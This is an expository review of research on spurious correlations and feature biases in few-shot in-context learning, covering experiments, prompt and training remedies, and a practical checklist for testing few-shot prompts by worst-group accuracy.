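*In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues, 2024) created a feature bias through training and then looked for it inside the model. The researchers used Waterbirds, a set of pictures in which waterbirds usually appear against water and landbirds against land. A separate vision model turned each picture into a list of numbers. A transformer with 80 million parameters then received the lists for up to 512 labelled pictures, followed by the list for a new picture to classify. The background matched the bird in 90% of the labelled pictures, so only the other 10% provided evidence against classifying birds by background.

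The researchers first trained the transformer in the standard way, on sequences in which the new picture came from the same skewed collection. Because the task was always the same, the transformer learned it in its weights and did not use the demonstrations. Its accuracy was about the same with two demonstrations as with 512. It was also less accurate when the background did not match the bird.

To make the model use its context, the researchers shuffled the numbers that represent each picture, using a new order for each sequence. To discourage it from relying on the background, they also changed the pictures it had to classify during training so that the background no longer predicted the bird, although it still tended to in the demonstrations. After this training, the model outperformed two established methods, including one designed for spurious correlations, at nearly all prompt lengths.

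Further tests suggest that the model had learned to disregard the background in particular, even when the demonstrations supported using it. When the researchers swapped the two labels in the demonstrations, overall accuracy fell by only about 2 points, so the model did learn from the prompt what the labels meant. But when they made the background the correct answer, accuracy was 54.4%. It rose only to 58.5% with balanced demonstrations, in which the type of bird no longer predicted the label.

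Consistent with this, linear predictors became less and less accurate at identifying the background across the model's later layers, while in the model with standard training they could still identify it. Training apparently taught the model to discard information about the background before producing an answer. If language models acquire some of their feature biases this way, more demonstrations might not overcome those biases, because the later layers would no longer hold the information needed to follow the other feature.

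Harutyunyan and colleagues also made the background easier to extract by adding a fixed pattern to the numbers for each picture. This raised a linear predictor's accuracy at identifying the background from about 65% to 100%. The model that had learned to ignore the original background now followed the new signal completely, scoring 100% on pictures whose background matched the bird and 0% on the others. It had therefore learned to ignore the background only in its original form, and this training failed when the background became easier to extract.

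Training on many different tasks gave broader protection. The researchers took pairs of species from 191 categories of animals and plants and copied some of the numbers for one species into pictures of the other, which created a different spurious feature for each task. The resulting model hardly relied on such features with species it had never seen, and it also did well on the original Waterbirds. It still failed completely on the version with the added pattern, and handled the pattern only when it was less than about 40% as strong as an average picture.

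In the same experiments, the researchers sometimes asked the model for the label of a picture already in the prompt, which an induction head could supply by copying. When training included these questions, it typically got past an early plateau after about 3,000 steps instead of 10,000, and accuracy improved modestly. Copying may therefore help a model start learning from its context, but most of the protection against spurious features came from the other changes.

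Most of these results are for images, although the researchers found that standard training failed in the same two ways on MultiNLI, with negation as the spurious feature. They also trained their models directly on in-context classification, while a language model learns it as a by-product of predicting text. The experiments show that training can produce a strong feature bias and suggest how, but they do not show that GPT-3's preference for sentiment arose in the same way.

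### Shortcuts that form before a general circuit

Liao and Liang (2026), in *Shortcut Before Circuit*, tested whether the training data determines which of two rules a model adopts when both always fit. They trained transformers with 26 million parameters on an artificial language of statements assigning values to items. Each document assigned one item an old value several times and then a new value once, and the model later had to give the item's current value. The answer was always both the most recent value and the rarest, so a model could follow either rule without making a mistake. The film and restaurant prompt has the same ambiguity, but here the ambiguity lasted throughout training.

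Liao and Liang trained 75 models, using 25 versions of the data with three random seeds each. All reached at least 99.9% accuracy. To find out which rule a model used, they edited test documents so that the old value appeared once and the new value appeared several times but was still the most recent. A model that relied on rarity should move towards the old value.

In 13 of the 25 versions of the data, the share of test documents on which the edit moved the model towards the old value differed by more than 30 percentage points between models trained with different seeds. In the most extreme case, the shares for the three seeds were 9.8%, 47.7% and 97.7%. With only one model trained, either the lowest or the highest share would have looked conclusive.

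The timing of learning was much more consistent. Many models first relied on a simpler shortcut, copying the value at a fixed distance from the end of the document. When the correct value could be at any of three distances, this shortcut was right a third of the time, and the models' accuracy levelled off within 2% of that. They then switched abruptly to a general circuit that found the right item and retrieved its value. The switch came after roughly 4,200 to 6,100 steps on average when the old value appeared three times, but after about 400 when it appeared 12 or 16 times.

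Testing a model too early gave misleading results. In 32 of the 75 runs, the edit test pointed strongly away from rarity just before the switch, when the model had no retrieval circuit and was not choosing between recency and rarity. Waiting for the circuit to form was not enough either. One model could retrieve values perfectly by step 5,000, but its apparent rule reversed around step 12,000 while its accuracy stayed at 100%.

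Liao and Liang conclude that the data determines when a mechanism appears but not which one. Their averages suggest that the data may also influence which one appears. Across seeds, the average share of documents on which the edit favoured the old value rose from 47.9% with three repetitions to 96.2% with twelve, then fell to 87.9% with sixteen. The data seems to have made one kind of behaviour more likely without determining the outcome of any single run.

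Some of the difference in feature biases between davinci and text-davinci-002 could come from chance in training instead of the data or the instruction tuning, and comparing one copy of each model cannot rule that out. Chance probably matters less for sentiment and topic than for recency and rarity in the artificial language. Ordinary text contains plenty of praise and complaints about both restaurants and films, so sentiment and topic often vary independently in training, and a model that confused them would make worse predictions. The preference may differ from one training run to the next when two features nearly always occur together in the training text.

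## Changing the feature a model follows

A user may want reviews sorted by topic when the model tends to sort them by sentiment. Most users cannot retrain the model, so they have to change the prompt. Si and colleagues tested four such changes, one at a time, on davinci and text-davinci-002, and measured how much each raised the h-accuracy of the intended feature.

### Four changes to the prompt

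The table shows what each change looked like when the intended feature was topic, the film-or-restaurant choice.

| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| Meaningful label words | "movie" and "other" replace 1 and 0, after the question "Source?" |
| Instruction | The prompt opens with a request to say whether a review comes from IMDb (1) or Yelp (0) |
| Explanation | "The review is from Yelp reviews. Therefore, the answer is 0." |
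| Disambiguating examples | Eight of the 16 demonstrations fit only the topic rule, such as a favourable restaurant review labelled 0 |

The explanations came from a fixed template and appeared between each review and its label. All four changes require the user to know which feature is intended. Disambiguating examples also require labelled texts on which the rival feature gives the wrong answer.

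The next table gives the average h-accuracy of the intended feature with no change, followed by the gain from each change in percentage points. The default feature is the dataset's own, such as entailment, and the alternative is the feature that competes with it. The default rows leave out sentiment, which both models already followed on most inputs.

| Model and intended feature | No change | Label words | Instruction | Explanation | Disambiguating examples |
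|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci, default | 39.5 | +11.9 | +1.6 | +14.4 | +12.9 |
| text-davinci-002, default | 59.1 | +7.1 | +12.2 | +6.9 | +9.4 |
| davinci, alternative | 46.9 | +15.6 | −2.4 | +14.3 | +18.6 |
| text-davinci-002, alternative | 30.5 | +24.4 | +24.2 | +33.8 | +21.1 |

Instructions barely helped steer davinci, the base model, towards the intended feature. On the film and restaurant reviews, an instruction to sort by topic lowered the share of inputs on which it followed topic from 43.9% to 22.4%. For text-davinci-002, the instruction-tuned model, a single instruction was slightly more effective than replacing half of the demonstrations. Si and colleagues see such results as a sign that in-context learning may fail to use the information in the demonstrations. One would expect the same of a model that mostly recognises familiar tasks.

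Explanations moved text-davinci-002 furthest towards the alternative feature, though the average still reached only 64.3%. They may work well because they split the task into two steps, letting the model write that a review ends in an exclamation mark before it outputs a digit.

The averages may not rank the changes correctly. For text-davinci-002 and the default feature, the paper's results for individual features imply that explanations gained about 11 points rather than 6.9, which would put them close to instructions. Si and colleagues also didn't test the changes together, so their results don't show whether an instruction and disambiguating examples would work better together than either does alone.

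### Which label words work

On MultiNLI, the natural language inference dataset, the effect of label words depended heavily on the feature. The table shows text-davinci-002's starting score for each alternative feature and the gain from each change.

| Alternative feature | No change | Label words | Instruction | Explanation | Disambiguating examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genre (government or fiction) | 28.7 | +66.8 | +42.0 | +47.7 | +37.3 |
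| Genre (government or telephone) | 39.5 | +58.2 | +41.3 | +51.8 | +45.9 |
| Hypothesis length | 27.3 | −4.5 | +6.8 | +26.5 | +12.8 |
| Negation | 34.7 | −0.9 | +28.7 | +9.1 | +0.7 |
| Word overlap | 39.2 | −3.2 | −3.8 | +3.1 | +12.7 |

With "government" and "fiction" as labels, the model followed genre on 95.5% of the test inputs. Label words did not help with length or overlap. Si and colleagues conclude that models are hard to steer towards features unrelated to meaning.

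The label words were not equally informative. The genre labels named the two genres, while the labels for length, negation and overlap were "yes" and "no" after a short question such as "Shorter?" or "Overlap?". Si and colleagues also used "yes" and "no" for entailment, so these words may have led the model back to the feature it already tended to use.

The other datasets support this explanation. On BoolQ, the labels "be" and "do" raised text-davinci-002's use of the question word from 20.3% to 99.9%, and "long" and "short" raised its use of passage length from 25.4% to 64.0%. Its use of overlap fell from 28.7% to 21.5% when the labels were "yes" and "no". On reviews, "short" and "long" raised the use of length from 1.4% to 72.3%, so label words can convey length. Final punctuation is a partial exception, since the labels "period" and "other" raised its use only from 0.9% to 3.4%. A fairer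 test on MultiNLI would use "shorter" and "longer" instead of "yes" and "no".

Word overlap may still be hard for the model to use, since none of the four changes raised it above 51.9%, about what guessing would give.

### What an average gain can hide

When a model strongly prefers another feature, a large average gain can hide near-total failure on some intended features. The table gives the percentage of reviews on which text-davinci-002 followed each feature instead of sentiment.

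| Intended feature | No change | Label words | Instruction | Explanation | Disambiguating examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 7.6 | 99.5 | 98.9 | 73.6 | 99.3 |
| Length | 1.4 | 72.3 | 18.9 | 57.4 | 23.9 |
| A single word | 2.2 | 22.4 | 31.4 | 32.6 | 34.3 |
| Words in capitals | 1.6 | 12.8 | 38.3 | 44.0 | 43.8 |
| Final punctuation | 0.9 | 3.4 | 15.6 | 49.5 | 2.0 |

(The paper's scores for the two features don't add up to 100 in two of these cells, so 22.4 and 15.6 may be misprints for 12.4 and 14.6.)

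Eight disambiguating examples raised the average score across these features from 2.7% to 39.6%, a larger gain than on any of the other three datasets. But the score for topic rose by 91.7 points, far more than for any other feature, while the score for final punctuation rose by only 1.1 points. The average therefore overstates how much the examples helped with punctuation.

The size of a gain also doesn't show whether the model now does the intended task. Disambiguating examples added 42.2 points for words in capitals, but the model still followed sentiment on most reviews. A model that started at 45% would follow the intended feature on most reviews after a gain of only 10 points. The final score is therefore more useful than the gain for choosing a prompt.

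Si and colleagues steered text-davinci-002 towards length on both online comments and reviews, so their results show how much the competing feature matters. The instructions were nearly identical, with a threshold of 40 words in both. On the comments, where the model had no clear preference between length and toxicity, the instruction led it to follow length on 80.4% of the inputs. On the reviews, where length competed with sentiment, it followed length on 18.9%. With explanations, the figures were 96.4% on the comments and 57.4% on the reviews, and with disambiguating examples they were 69.0% and 23.9%. The texts also differ, but the model's strong preference for sentiment is the obvious reason for the gap.

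### Demonstrations that rule out the rival

Choosing better demonstrations doesn't lengthen a prompt. Tong and colleagues give an example with countries and cities. "Japan → Tokyo" and "France → Paris" fit both "name the capital" and "name the largest city", so the right answer for the USA could be Washington or New York. "Australia → Sydney" and "Turkey → Istanbul" rule out "name the capital".

The sports task asked Qwen models to match countries with sports. Its ambiguous demonstrations used sports that several rules could explain, while the identifying ones used a country's distinctive national or traditional sport. With eight demonstrations, switching from ambiguous to identifying ones raised the 30-billion-parameter model's score from 16.4% to 55.9%. The 235-billion-parameter model also gained about 40 points.

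With ambiguous examples, the larger model did only 3.8 points better than the smaller one, so it had little advantage in guessing the rule from weak evidence. However, the two pools contained different sports, and the distinctive sports may have helped the models in ways other than ruling out rival rules. A user also has to think of the rival rules before choosing examples that rule them out.

### How many demonstrations a description is worth

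For text-davinci-002, one instruction did about as much as eight disambiguating examples. Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, turn this kind of comparison into a general measure. They ask how many extra demonstrations a model would need, without a description of the task, to do as well as it does with one. Let $R_{\text{desc}}(n)$ be the model's error with the description and $n$ demonstrations, and $R_{\text{base}}(t)$ its error with $t$ demonstrations alone. The description's value, which they call its effective sample size (ESS), is

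$$\text{ESS}_n = n^* - n, \qquad \text{where } R_{\text{base}}(n^*) = R_{\text{desc}}(n)$$

and $n^*$ is the smallest number that satisfies the condition. If a model with a description and four demonstrations does as well as it would with 14 demonstrations and no description, the description is worth ten.

The theory is about linear regression, not text classification. Each output is a weighted sum of several numbers plus random noise, and the learner has to infer the weights. A description supplies an estimate of the weights and has two properties: specificity (how little uncertainty it leaves) and reliability (the probability that it is about the right task).

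When a task has five weights and a description gives each to within a standard deviation of 0.1, the description helps an ideal learner that has seen no demonstrations as much as about 106 demonstrations would. If there is a 10% chance that the description belongs to a different task, it is worth only about 4.7 demonstrations. Making it more specific then hardly helps, because nothing in the prompt shows whether it applies. After 100 demonstrations, which provide that evidence, the same unreliable description is worth another 83.5 demonstrations. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend giving demonstrations along with any instruction that might be wrong.

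A simpler test had language models estimate an average. Each prompt gave a few numbers from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 60 as demonstrations, and the model had to predict the next one. The description added that the distribution's mean was drawn from another normal distribution, for example with mean 510 and standard deviation 10. A description that precise carries as much information about the mean as $(60/10)^2 = 36$ demonstrations. The table gives the description's median value with one, two and four demonstrations. For an ideal predictor on the same tasks, the value was 34.6.

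| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 10 | 35 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.8 | 35 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2.0 | 35 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 5.5 | 34* |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2.7 | 24* |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | not tested | 28 |

(For the scores with an asterisk, the comparison uses the ideal predictor's error without a description, because these models never did as well without the description as with it.)

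Without reasoning, every model got less than a third of the value that the ideal predictor did. With reasoning, four of the six predicted almost as well as the ideal predictor. The comparison is cleanest for Opus 4.6, whose two runs differed only in the reasoning setting. For the open-weight models, the software and other settings also differed.

A precise description also has a more accurate mean, so a model could do well by trusting it regardless of the stated precision. To check whether models did this, Nguyen and colleagues changed the stated standard deviation from 10 to 30 and kept the rest of the description. The ideal predictor's value fell to 13.7, and the values for GPT-6 Sol, Opus 4.6 and Gemma 4 31B with reasoning fell to between 11 and 14, so these models used the stated precision. When the description said "give or take" instead of naming a distribution, Haiku 5.5 often repeated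 the stated mean, even when it reasoned.

A smaller experiment used descriptions in words, which are closer to ordinary instructions. Models sorted messages into two folders according to a hidden rule based on two of six properties, such as whether the message requests a payment or concerns travel. There were 60 possible rules, and a specific note narrowed them to two. When the prompt already contained two sorted messages, adding the note helped an ideal predictor as much as adding 11.4 more sorted messages. The equivalent was 9.9 messages for Haiku 5.5 and 9.5 for GPT-6 Sol with reasoning.

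GPT-6 Sol without reasoning got a higher figure, 13.5, because it learned slowly from sorted messages, not because it used the note better. Its error with the note was 0.130, compared with 0.027 for the ideal predictor, and it needed many sorted messages to match even that. The number of demonstrations a description is worth therefore needs to be read alongside the error.

None of these tasks used a description that conflicted with a strong preference of the model. The six message properties varied independently, and no familiar task such as sentiment classification competed with the rule. Current models with reasoning can combine a description with examples well, which makes instructions more promising than they were for davinci, but these results don't show that an instruction would now overcome a preference like text-davinci-002's for sentiment over punctuation.

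### Weakening a spurious cue

A user can name the intended feature in an instruction but may not know that the demonstrations contain a spurious cue. Only some remedies require the user to identify the cue first.

A user can break the correlation between a cue and the labels by adding or swapping demonstrations until the cue appears equally often with each label. When Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 restaurant reviews, balancing mentions of food removed most of an already small bias. To do this, the user has to find labelled examples of the rare combinations, such as complaints about food when most of the collected examples praise it.

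Many more examples can be added without knowing the cue, but whether they help depends on the rest of the prompt. Sun, Xiao and colleagues (2024) tested this with ChatGPT in *Exploring and Mitigating Shortcut Learning for Generative Large Language Models*, using HANS, the dataset in which shared words wrongly suggest entailment. They measured reliance on the shortcut as accuracy on entailment pairs minus accuracy on non-entailment pairs. The table gives overall accuracy, with this gap in brackets.

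| Prompt | 4 examples | 16 examples | 64 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction, "yes" and "no" | 72.35 (20.3) | 72.35 (23.1) | 76.20 (24.8) |
| No instruction, "yes" and "no" | 70.00 (18.8) | 71.00 (28.8) | 77.00 (2.4) |
| No instruction, symbols as labels | 58.05 (none) | 65.60 (1.6) | 76.05 (0.5) |

When the prompt included an ordinary instruction, using sixteen times as many examples did not reduce the gap. Without the instruction, the gap nearly disappeared with 64 examples but not with 16. Replacing "yes" and "no" with meaningless symbols such as "A4" and "B6" kept the gap small throughout, though the model needed many examples to learn the task.

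Sun and colleagues argue that instruction tuning or training on human feedback teaches a model to link a task, a feature and a label, such as inference, word overlap and "yes", and that removing the familiar instruction and labels makes this link less likely to affect the answer. They found a clear gap in instruction-tuned models and little or none in base models. But the base models were also less accurate than ChatGPT, and a model that cannot do a task may show no gap either. Base models can also use this shortcut, since davinci followed word overlap more often than entailment in the main test by Si and colleagues.

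Their method, FSLI (short for "Forget Spurious correlations and Learn from In-context information"), is meant to give the benefit of symbols with shorter prompts. One version, mixed prompts, uses symbols as labels but explains the task and the symbols only in the first example. The other, mixed labels, labels some examples with ordinary words such as "yes" and others with symbols. The table gives results with 16 examples. It includes PAWS, a set of question pairs that share many words whether or not they mean the same thing, and SST-2 sentences selected for containing words such as "film".

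| Dataset | Ordinary prompt | Mixed prompts | Mixed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | 72.35 (23.10) | 70.63 (none) | 68.30 (none) |
| PAWS | 81.17 (14.34) | 83.50 (1.67) | 77.20 (none) |
| SST-2 | 90.55 (8.30) | 96.85 (1.90) | 95.20 (none) |

Mixed prompts nearly removed the gap on all three datasets, lowered accuracy on HANS by about 2 points, and raised it on the other two. They also worked with only four examples, raising accuracy on PAWS from 79.50% to 85.33% and reducing the gap from 21.66 to 6.00. Mixed labels lowered accuracy by about 4 points on HANS and PAWS. "None" in these results means only that the model was no worse on the label that the shortcut works against. It may have been better on that label, which would be a bias in the other direction.

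The user does not need to know the cue for either version. When Sun and colleagues named the cue, by adding a sentence telling ChatGPT to consider the meaning and not focus on overlapping words, the gap hardly narrowed, and accuracy fell when there were few examples.

FSLI targets cues that a model brings from training. The demonstrations in these tests were a balanced random sample with no planted cues. Symbols push the model to learn from the demonstrations instead of its earlier associations, so they could even make it more likely to pick up a planted trigger or a difference in length.

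### Training a model to use the evidence

Developers who can change a model's weights can also fine-tune it. Tamkin and colleagues fine-tuned davinci on ambiguous prompts from AmbiBench, their set of simple sentences in which either of two features could decide the label. They trained the model on 272 prompts, each containing 4 to 20 labelled sentences, from four of the six tasks and tested it on the other two. They did this three times, holding out a different pair of features each time.

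The fine-tuned models matched text-davinci-002 on features they had not seen in training, and appeared to beat it over the first eight examples. As a control, Tamkin and colleagues trained davinci on similar prompts in which only one feature varied, such as sentences about either people or animals, all set indoors. That training brought no improvement, so practice with the sentence format was not enough. The model apparently needed practice working out which of two varying features decided the label.

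This suggests why training on human feedback might help models with ambiguous tasks. Some of the training data for OpenAI's feedback-trained models combined instructions with a few examples. If some of those instructions were ambiguous, the models could have learned the same skill. OpenAI did not release the data, so this is a guess.

The method requires few resources, and the developer does not need to list in advance the features that will compete. But the training and test sentences came from similar templates, and none of the competing features in AmbiBench is as strong as sentiment was for GPT-3. No one has tested whether the skill would carry over to real reviews or overcome a strong preference.

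Consistency training addresses a cue in the prompt more directly. The developer adds a known biasing cue to a question and trains the model to give the same answer it gave without the cue. In the 2024 paper *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, training GPT-3.5 against one cue reduced biased reasoning by 86% on new tasks. It also reduced the effect of eight other cues by 37% on average.

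The method uses the model's own answers as the target, so it needs no correct labels. This also means training preserves whatever the model does when the cue is absent. A model that tends to classify reviews by sentiment would still do so after training, even for a user who wants them sorted by topic.

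## Effects on few-shot reliability and how to test for them

Accuracy on labelled test inputs may not reveal a problem with a prompt, because those inputs often come from the same source as the demonstrations and so contain the same cues.

### How a good average can hide a cue

Suppose that someone wants to classify reviews by sentiment, but most of the favourable reviews they have collected are about films and most of the unfavourable ones are about restaurants. The model labels 90% of reviews correctly when topic and sentiment point to the same label and 40% when they don't. If they agree in a share $q$ of the data, overall accuracy is

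$$\text{Acc} = q \times 90\% + (1-q) \times 40\%$$

With $q = 0.95$, accuracy is 87.5%, which looks acceptable. If the user applies the same prompt to reviews in which topic and sentiment agree only half the time, accuracy falls to 65%.

Measuring accuracy on the test reviews separately for each combination of label and cue reveals the problem before the data changes. The accuracies below are invented but give the same averages.

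| Group | Reviews per 1,000 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable, film | 475 | 92% |
| Unfavourable, restaurant | 475 | 88% |
| Favourable, restaurant | 25 | 50% |
| Unfavourable, film | 25 | 30% |

The lowest figure, 30%, is the worst-group accuracy. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), a paper on AI agents, measures reliance on a cue as the worst group's error minus the average error. Here the worst group's error is 70% and the average error is 12.5%, a difference of 57.5 percentage points.

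Large gaps also occur in real data. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) fine-tuned BERT to detect toxic comments and divided the test comments into 16 groups by label and by the identity mentioned, such as a religion. Average accuracy was 92.59%, but accuracy in the worst group was 58.97%. Because BERT was fine-tuned, the result doesn't show how large such gaps are for few-shot prompts.

### Drug use in hospital notes

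In *Spurious Correlations and Beyond*, Sakib, Zhu and colleagues (2025) asked models whether hospital notes recorded current drug use, past drug use or neither. They measured how often a model reported drug use when the correct answer was "none" or "unknown", and compared this false-positive rate between notes that recorded drinking or smoking and notes that did not. The table gives the rates for Llama 3.1 70B in per cent.

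| Prompt | Drinking | No drinking | Smoking | No smoking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 66.21 | 28.83 | 61.11 | 29.76 |
| Three demonstrations | 48.28 | 11.71 | 36.42 | 18.05 |
| Up to eight demonstrations | 45.52 | 10.81 | 30.25 | 20.00 |
| Warning against assumptions | 40.69 | 5.41 | 29.63 | 11.22 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 33.79 | 6.76 | 25.93 | 10.73 |

Three demonstrations made the model more accurate on these notes but barely changed the gap between drinkers and non-drinkers, which went from 37.4 to 36.6 points. The gap for smoking narrowed from 31.4 to 18.4 points. Sakib and colleagues had balanced the demonstrations, and both gaps were present without demonstrations, so the model probably learned the association in training, as they suggest.

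Without demonstrations, removing the mentions of alcohol from the notes lowered the false-positive rate for drinkers from 66.21% to 55.17%, so the mentions affected the answers. But the new rate was still nearly twice the rate for non-drinkers. Something else in the drinkers' notes, perhaps smoking, must explain much of the difference.

The gap varied by model. With three demonstrations, a version of Llama adapted to medicine had a larger gap for drinking (66.90% compared with 16.22%). Qwen-72B had a smaller gap for drinking (62.76% compared with 46.85%) and none for smoking.

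Llama 3.1 70B also had a higher false positive rate for men who drank (52.88%) than for women who drank (36.59%). Sakib and colleagues say that the difference between the sexes persists across models, but Qwen-72B's rate was higher for women (68.29%) than for men (60.58%). The percentages imply only about 41 notes on women who drank, so both differences are imprecise.

False-positive rates also leave out false negatives. A model that always answered "none" would have a false-positive rate of zero. Because the warning told the model to answer "none" when a note didn't mention something, a user would need to check whether the warning also made the model miss real drug use.

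### Political texts with outdated examples

In the hospital notes, the association came mainly from training, but *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (Mishra, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) shows how strongly demonstrations can also determine labels. Political scientists often give a model written definitions of their categories along with labelled examples. As with sentiment and topic, they can tell which one the model follows only when the definitions and examples conflict.

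One task was to sort reports of political violence in Pakistan into 12 categories. For each new report, a search program added the 20 most similar labelled reports to the prompt as demonstrations. The researchers swapped the labels "assassination" and "terrorism" in the definitions, in the demonstrations or in both. The table shows weighted F1, a score from 0 to 1 that accounts for both false positives and false negatives and gives common categories more weight.

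| Definitions | Demonstrations | Scored against | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | original | original labels | 0.774 | 0.806 |
| original | swapped | original labels | 0.455 | 0.430 |
| swapped | original | swapped labels | 0.370 | 0.392 |
| swapped | swapped | swapped labels | 0.739 | 0.793 |

Both models did badly when the definitions and demonstrations conflicted. Changing the demonstrations to match the swapped definitions roughly doubled their scores. A researcher who revises a definition but keeps the old labelled examples may therefore still get the old categories. The effect was much smaller on sentences from party manifestos, where Llama's score fell from 0.570 to 0.543 when the demonstrations were swapped. The swap affected only two of that task's 49 categories.

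Mishra and colleagues also tried giving each text the most common label among its retrieved examples, without using a language model. On the Pakistan reports, this vote achieved 93% of the test-set improvement that Mistral got from the demonstrations, and on the manifestos it achieved 75%. The improvement from demonstrations is therefore poor evidence that a model applies the definitions better, although the comparison doesn't prove that Mistral was counting labels.

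### Answers that change while accuracy stays the same

Accuracy can also stay level while many individual answers change. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put about 10,000 tokens of random letter strings before benchmark questions. Each model answered every question 20 times without this text and 20 times with it, twice for each of ten different texts. For question $i$, let $\Delta_i$ be the change in the share of correct answers. The researchers measured

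$$\text{average change} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Delta_i, \qquad \text{instability} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\Delta_i|$$

Suppose that, out of 100 questions, accuracy falls from 90% to 60% on ten, rises from 40% to 70% on ten others, and stays the same on the rest. The average change is zero, but the instability is 6 points. A third measure, worst-tail degradation, is the average loss on the 10% of questions where accuracy fell most, which is 30 points here.

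The table gives results on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam-style questions, with reasoning off or at its lowest setting. Zhang and colleagues subtracted the instability and degradation that they expected random variation between repeated answers to cause.

| Model | Accuracy without added text | Average change | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
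| GPT-5.4 | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0 | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 67.9 | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7 | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |

Overall accuracy changed in some tests. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gained 8.5 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 5.9 points on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions. But most average changes were small compared with the changes on individual questions.

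It is hard to predict which answers will change. On MMLU-Pro, the changes in one model were on average uncorrelated with those in another. Answers tended to change more on questions where a model was already uncertain, but the uncertainty did not predict whether they would get better or worse. Step-by-step reasoning helped but did not solve the problem. It reduced GPT-4.1's instability on MMLU-Pro from 4.3 to 1.3 points and its worst-tail degradation from 19.7 to 6.4.

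The random text contained no cue for any answer, so these results show general instability and not reliance on a spurious correlation. In a variation closer to few-shot prompting, the model first answered 20 other questions from the same dataset, which caused more instability than random text did. Two sets of demonstrations that produce the same accuracy might likewise lead the model to label many inputs differently, which matters if someone, such as a doctor, acts on each label.

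### Past episodes as demonstrations

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task through a series of actions. Some agents store records of earlier tasks and retrieve those similar to the current one. These records work much like demonstrations, except that the system selects them and the user may never read them.

*The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) gives the example of an agent that does household tasks in a simulated home. When the task is to heat something, its memory retrieves records that mention a microwave, and going to the microwave is also the right action. The agent may go to the microwave whenever a record mentions one, even if the new task doesn't need it.

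The paper tests three sources of misleading associations. The first is a common cause that is recorded in the data. In the microwave example, the type of task affects both which record is retrieved and which action is right. The second is a common cause missing from the data, such as a preference the user never stated. The third is selection, in which two unrelated things seem connected because of which episodes the memory kept.

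The researchers tested four memory systems with three models. The table shows the results for Qwen3.6-27B on the household tasks. Accuracy is for ordinary tasks, and the last three columns give the percentage of cases in which the agent's reasoning followed a misleading association.

| Memory system | Accuracy | Recorded cause | Unrecorded cause | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9 | 10.6 | 7.3 | 15.8 |
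| A-Mem | 76.3 | 39.5 | 61.8 | 33.2 |
| AriGraph | 86.2 | 52.7 | 77.4 | 45.8 |

Memory made the agent better at ordinary tasks but also more likely to follow misleading associations. The researchers attribute this to the memory system finding useful and misleading records in the same way, by their association with the current task. This is plausible. The test cases were built to trigger the misleading associations, so the percentages don't show how often such errors happen in normal use. An agent without memory also has no records to mislead it, which accounts for some of the difference. An agent whose memory holds similar episodes without the misleading associations would be a better comparison.

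Mistakes can also persist because the agent's actions become new records, so an action based on a false association can later serve as evidence for repeating it. The researchers' remedy, CAMEL, subtracts from each record's numerical representation whatever it shares with other records from the same situation. It also ranks records lower if their apparent relevance depends on features of the situation. With Llama 4 and a memory system called G-Memory, CAMEL reduced the three percentages on household tasks from 41.9, 57.6 and 34.2 to 22.9, 38.3 and 15.8, and raised accuracy from 83.4% to 91.0%.

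### Which models and tasks the evidence covers

Most direct evidence that cues in demonstrations distort text classification comes from models released between 2019 and 2024 (GPT-2 to Llama 3 8B). For multiple-choice questions, the always-(A) test extends the evidence to reasoning models from 2025. The tasks using hospital notes and political texts are realistic, but the models tested on them were open and had at most about 72 billion parameters.

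We can reasonably infer that few-shot labelling with the leading models of 2026 carries some risk, but neither the tests with irrelevant text nor those with agent memory measured it.

### A test for a few-shot prompt

A user can check a prompt without access to the model's weights. The table lists six steps and what each can and cannot detect.

| Step | Can detect | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| List properties that go with a label in the demonstrations, such as length, topic, source or a repeated phrase | Correlations that the user can recognise | Cues nobody thought of, and associations from training |
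| For each property, collect test inputs for all four combinations of label and cue | Errors on combinations that are rare in the original data | Cues that are not on the list |
| Report the accuracy of the worst group beside the average | A cue that harms one group | Why that group does badly |
| Swap the label words in every demonstration | Reliance on the usual meaning of the labels | Cues in the texts, which now go with the swapped labels |
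| Run the demonstrations in several random orders | Answers that depend on order | A cue that goes with the same label in every order |
| Run the same test inputs without demonstrations | Whether the demonstrations help or harm each group | Which property of the demonstrations is responsible |

A random sample contains few of the rare combinations, so it is important to collect them deliberately. If topic and sentiment agree in 95% of reviews, 200 random reviews will include only about ten where they disagree. An accuracy of 40% on ten reviews has a standard error of about 15 percentage points. With 100 reviews for each of the four combinations of topic and sentiment, the standard error for each is at most 5 points.

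The lowest of several group scores tends to underestimate that group's true accuracy. If the true accuracy were 80% in all four groups, the lowest score would average about 76%. A user who finds a group that seems weak should therefore test it again on new inputs.

A model may also do badly on a group because its texts are harder. Editing the cue out of the inputs, as Sakib and colleagues did with alcohol, helps separate the two explanations. If the answers hardly change, the cue probably isn't the main cause. The edit must not change the correct label.

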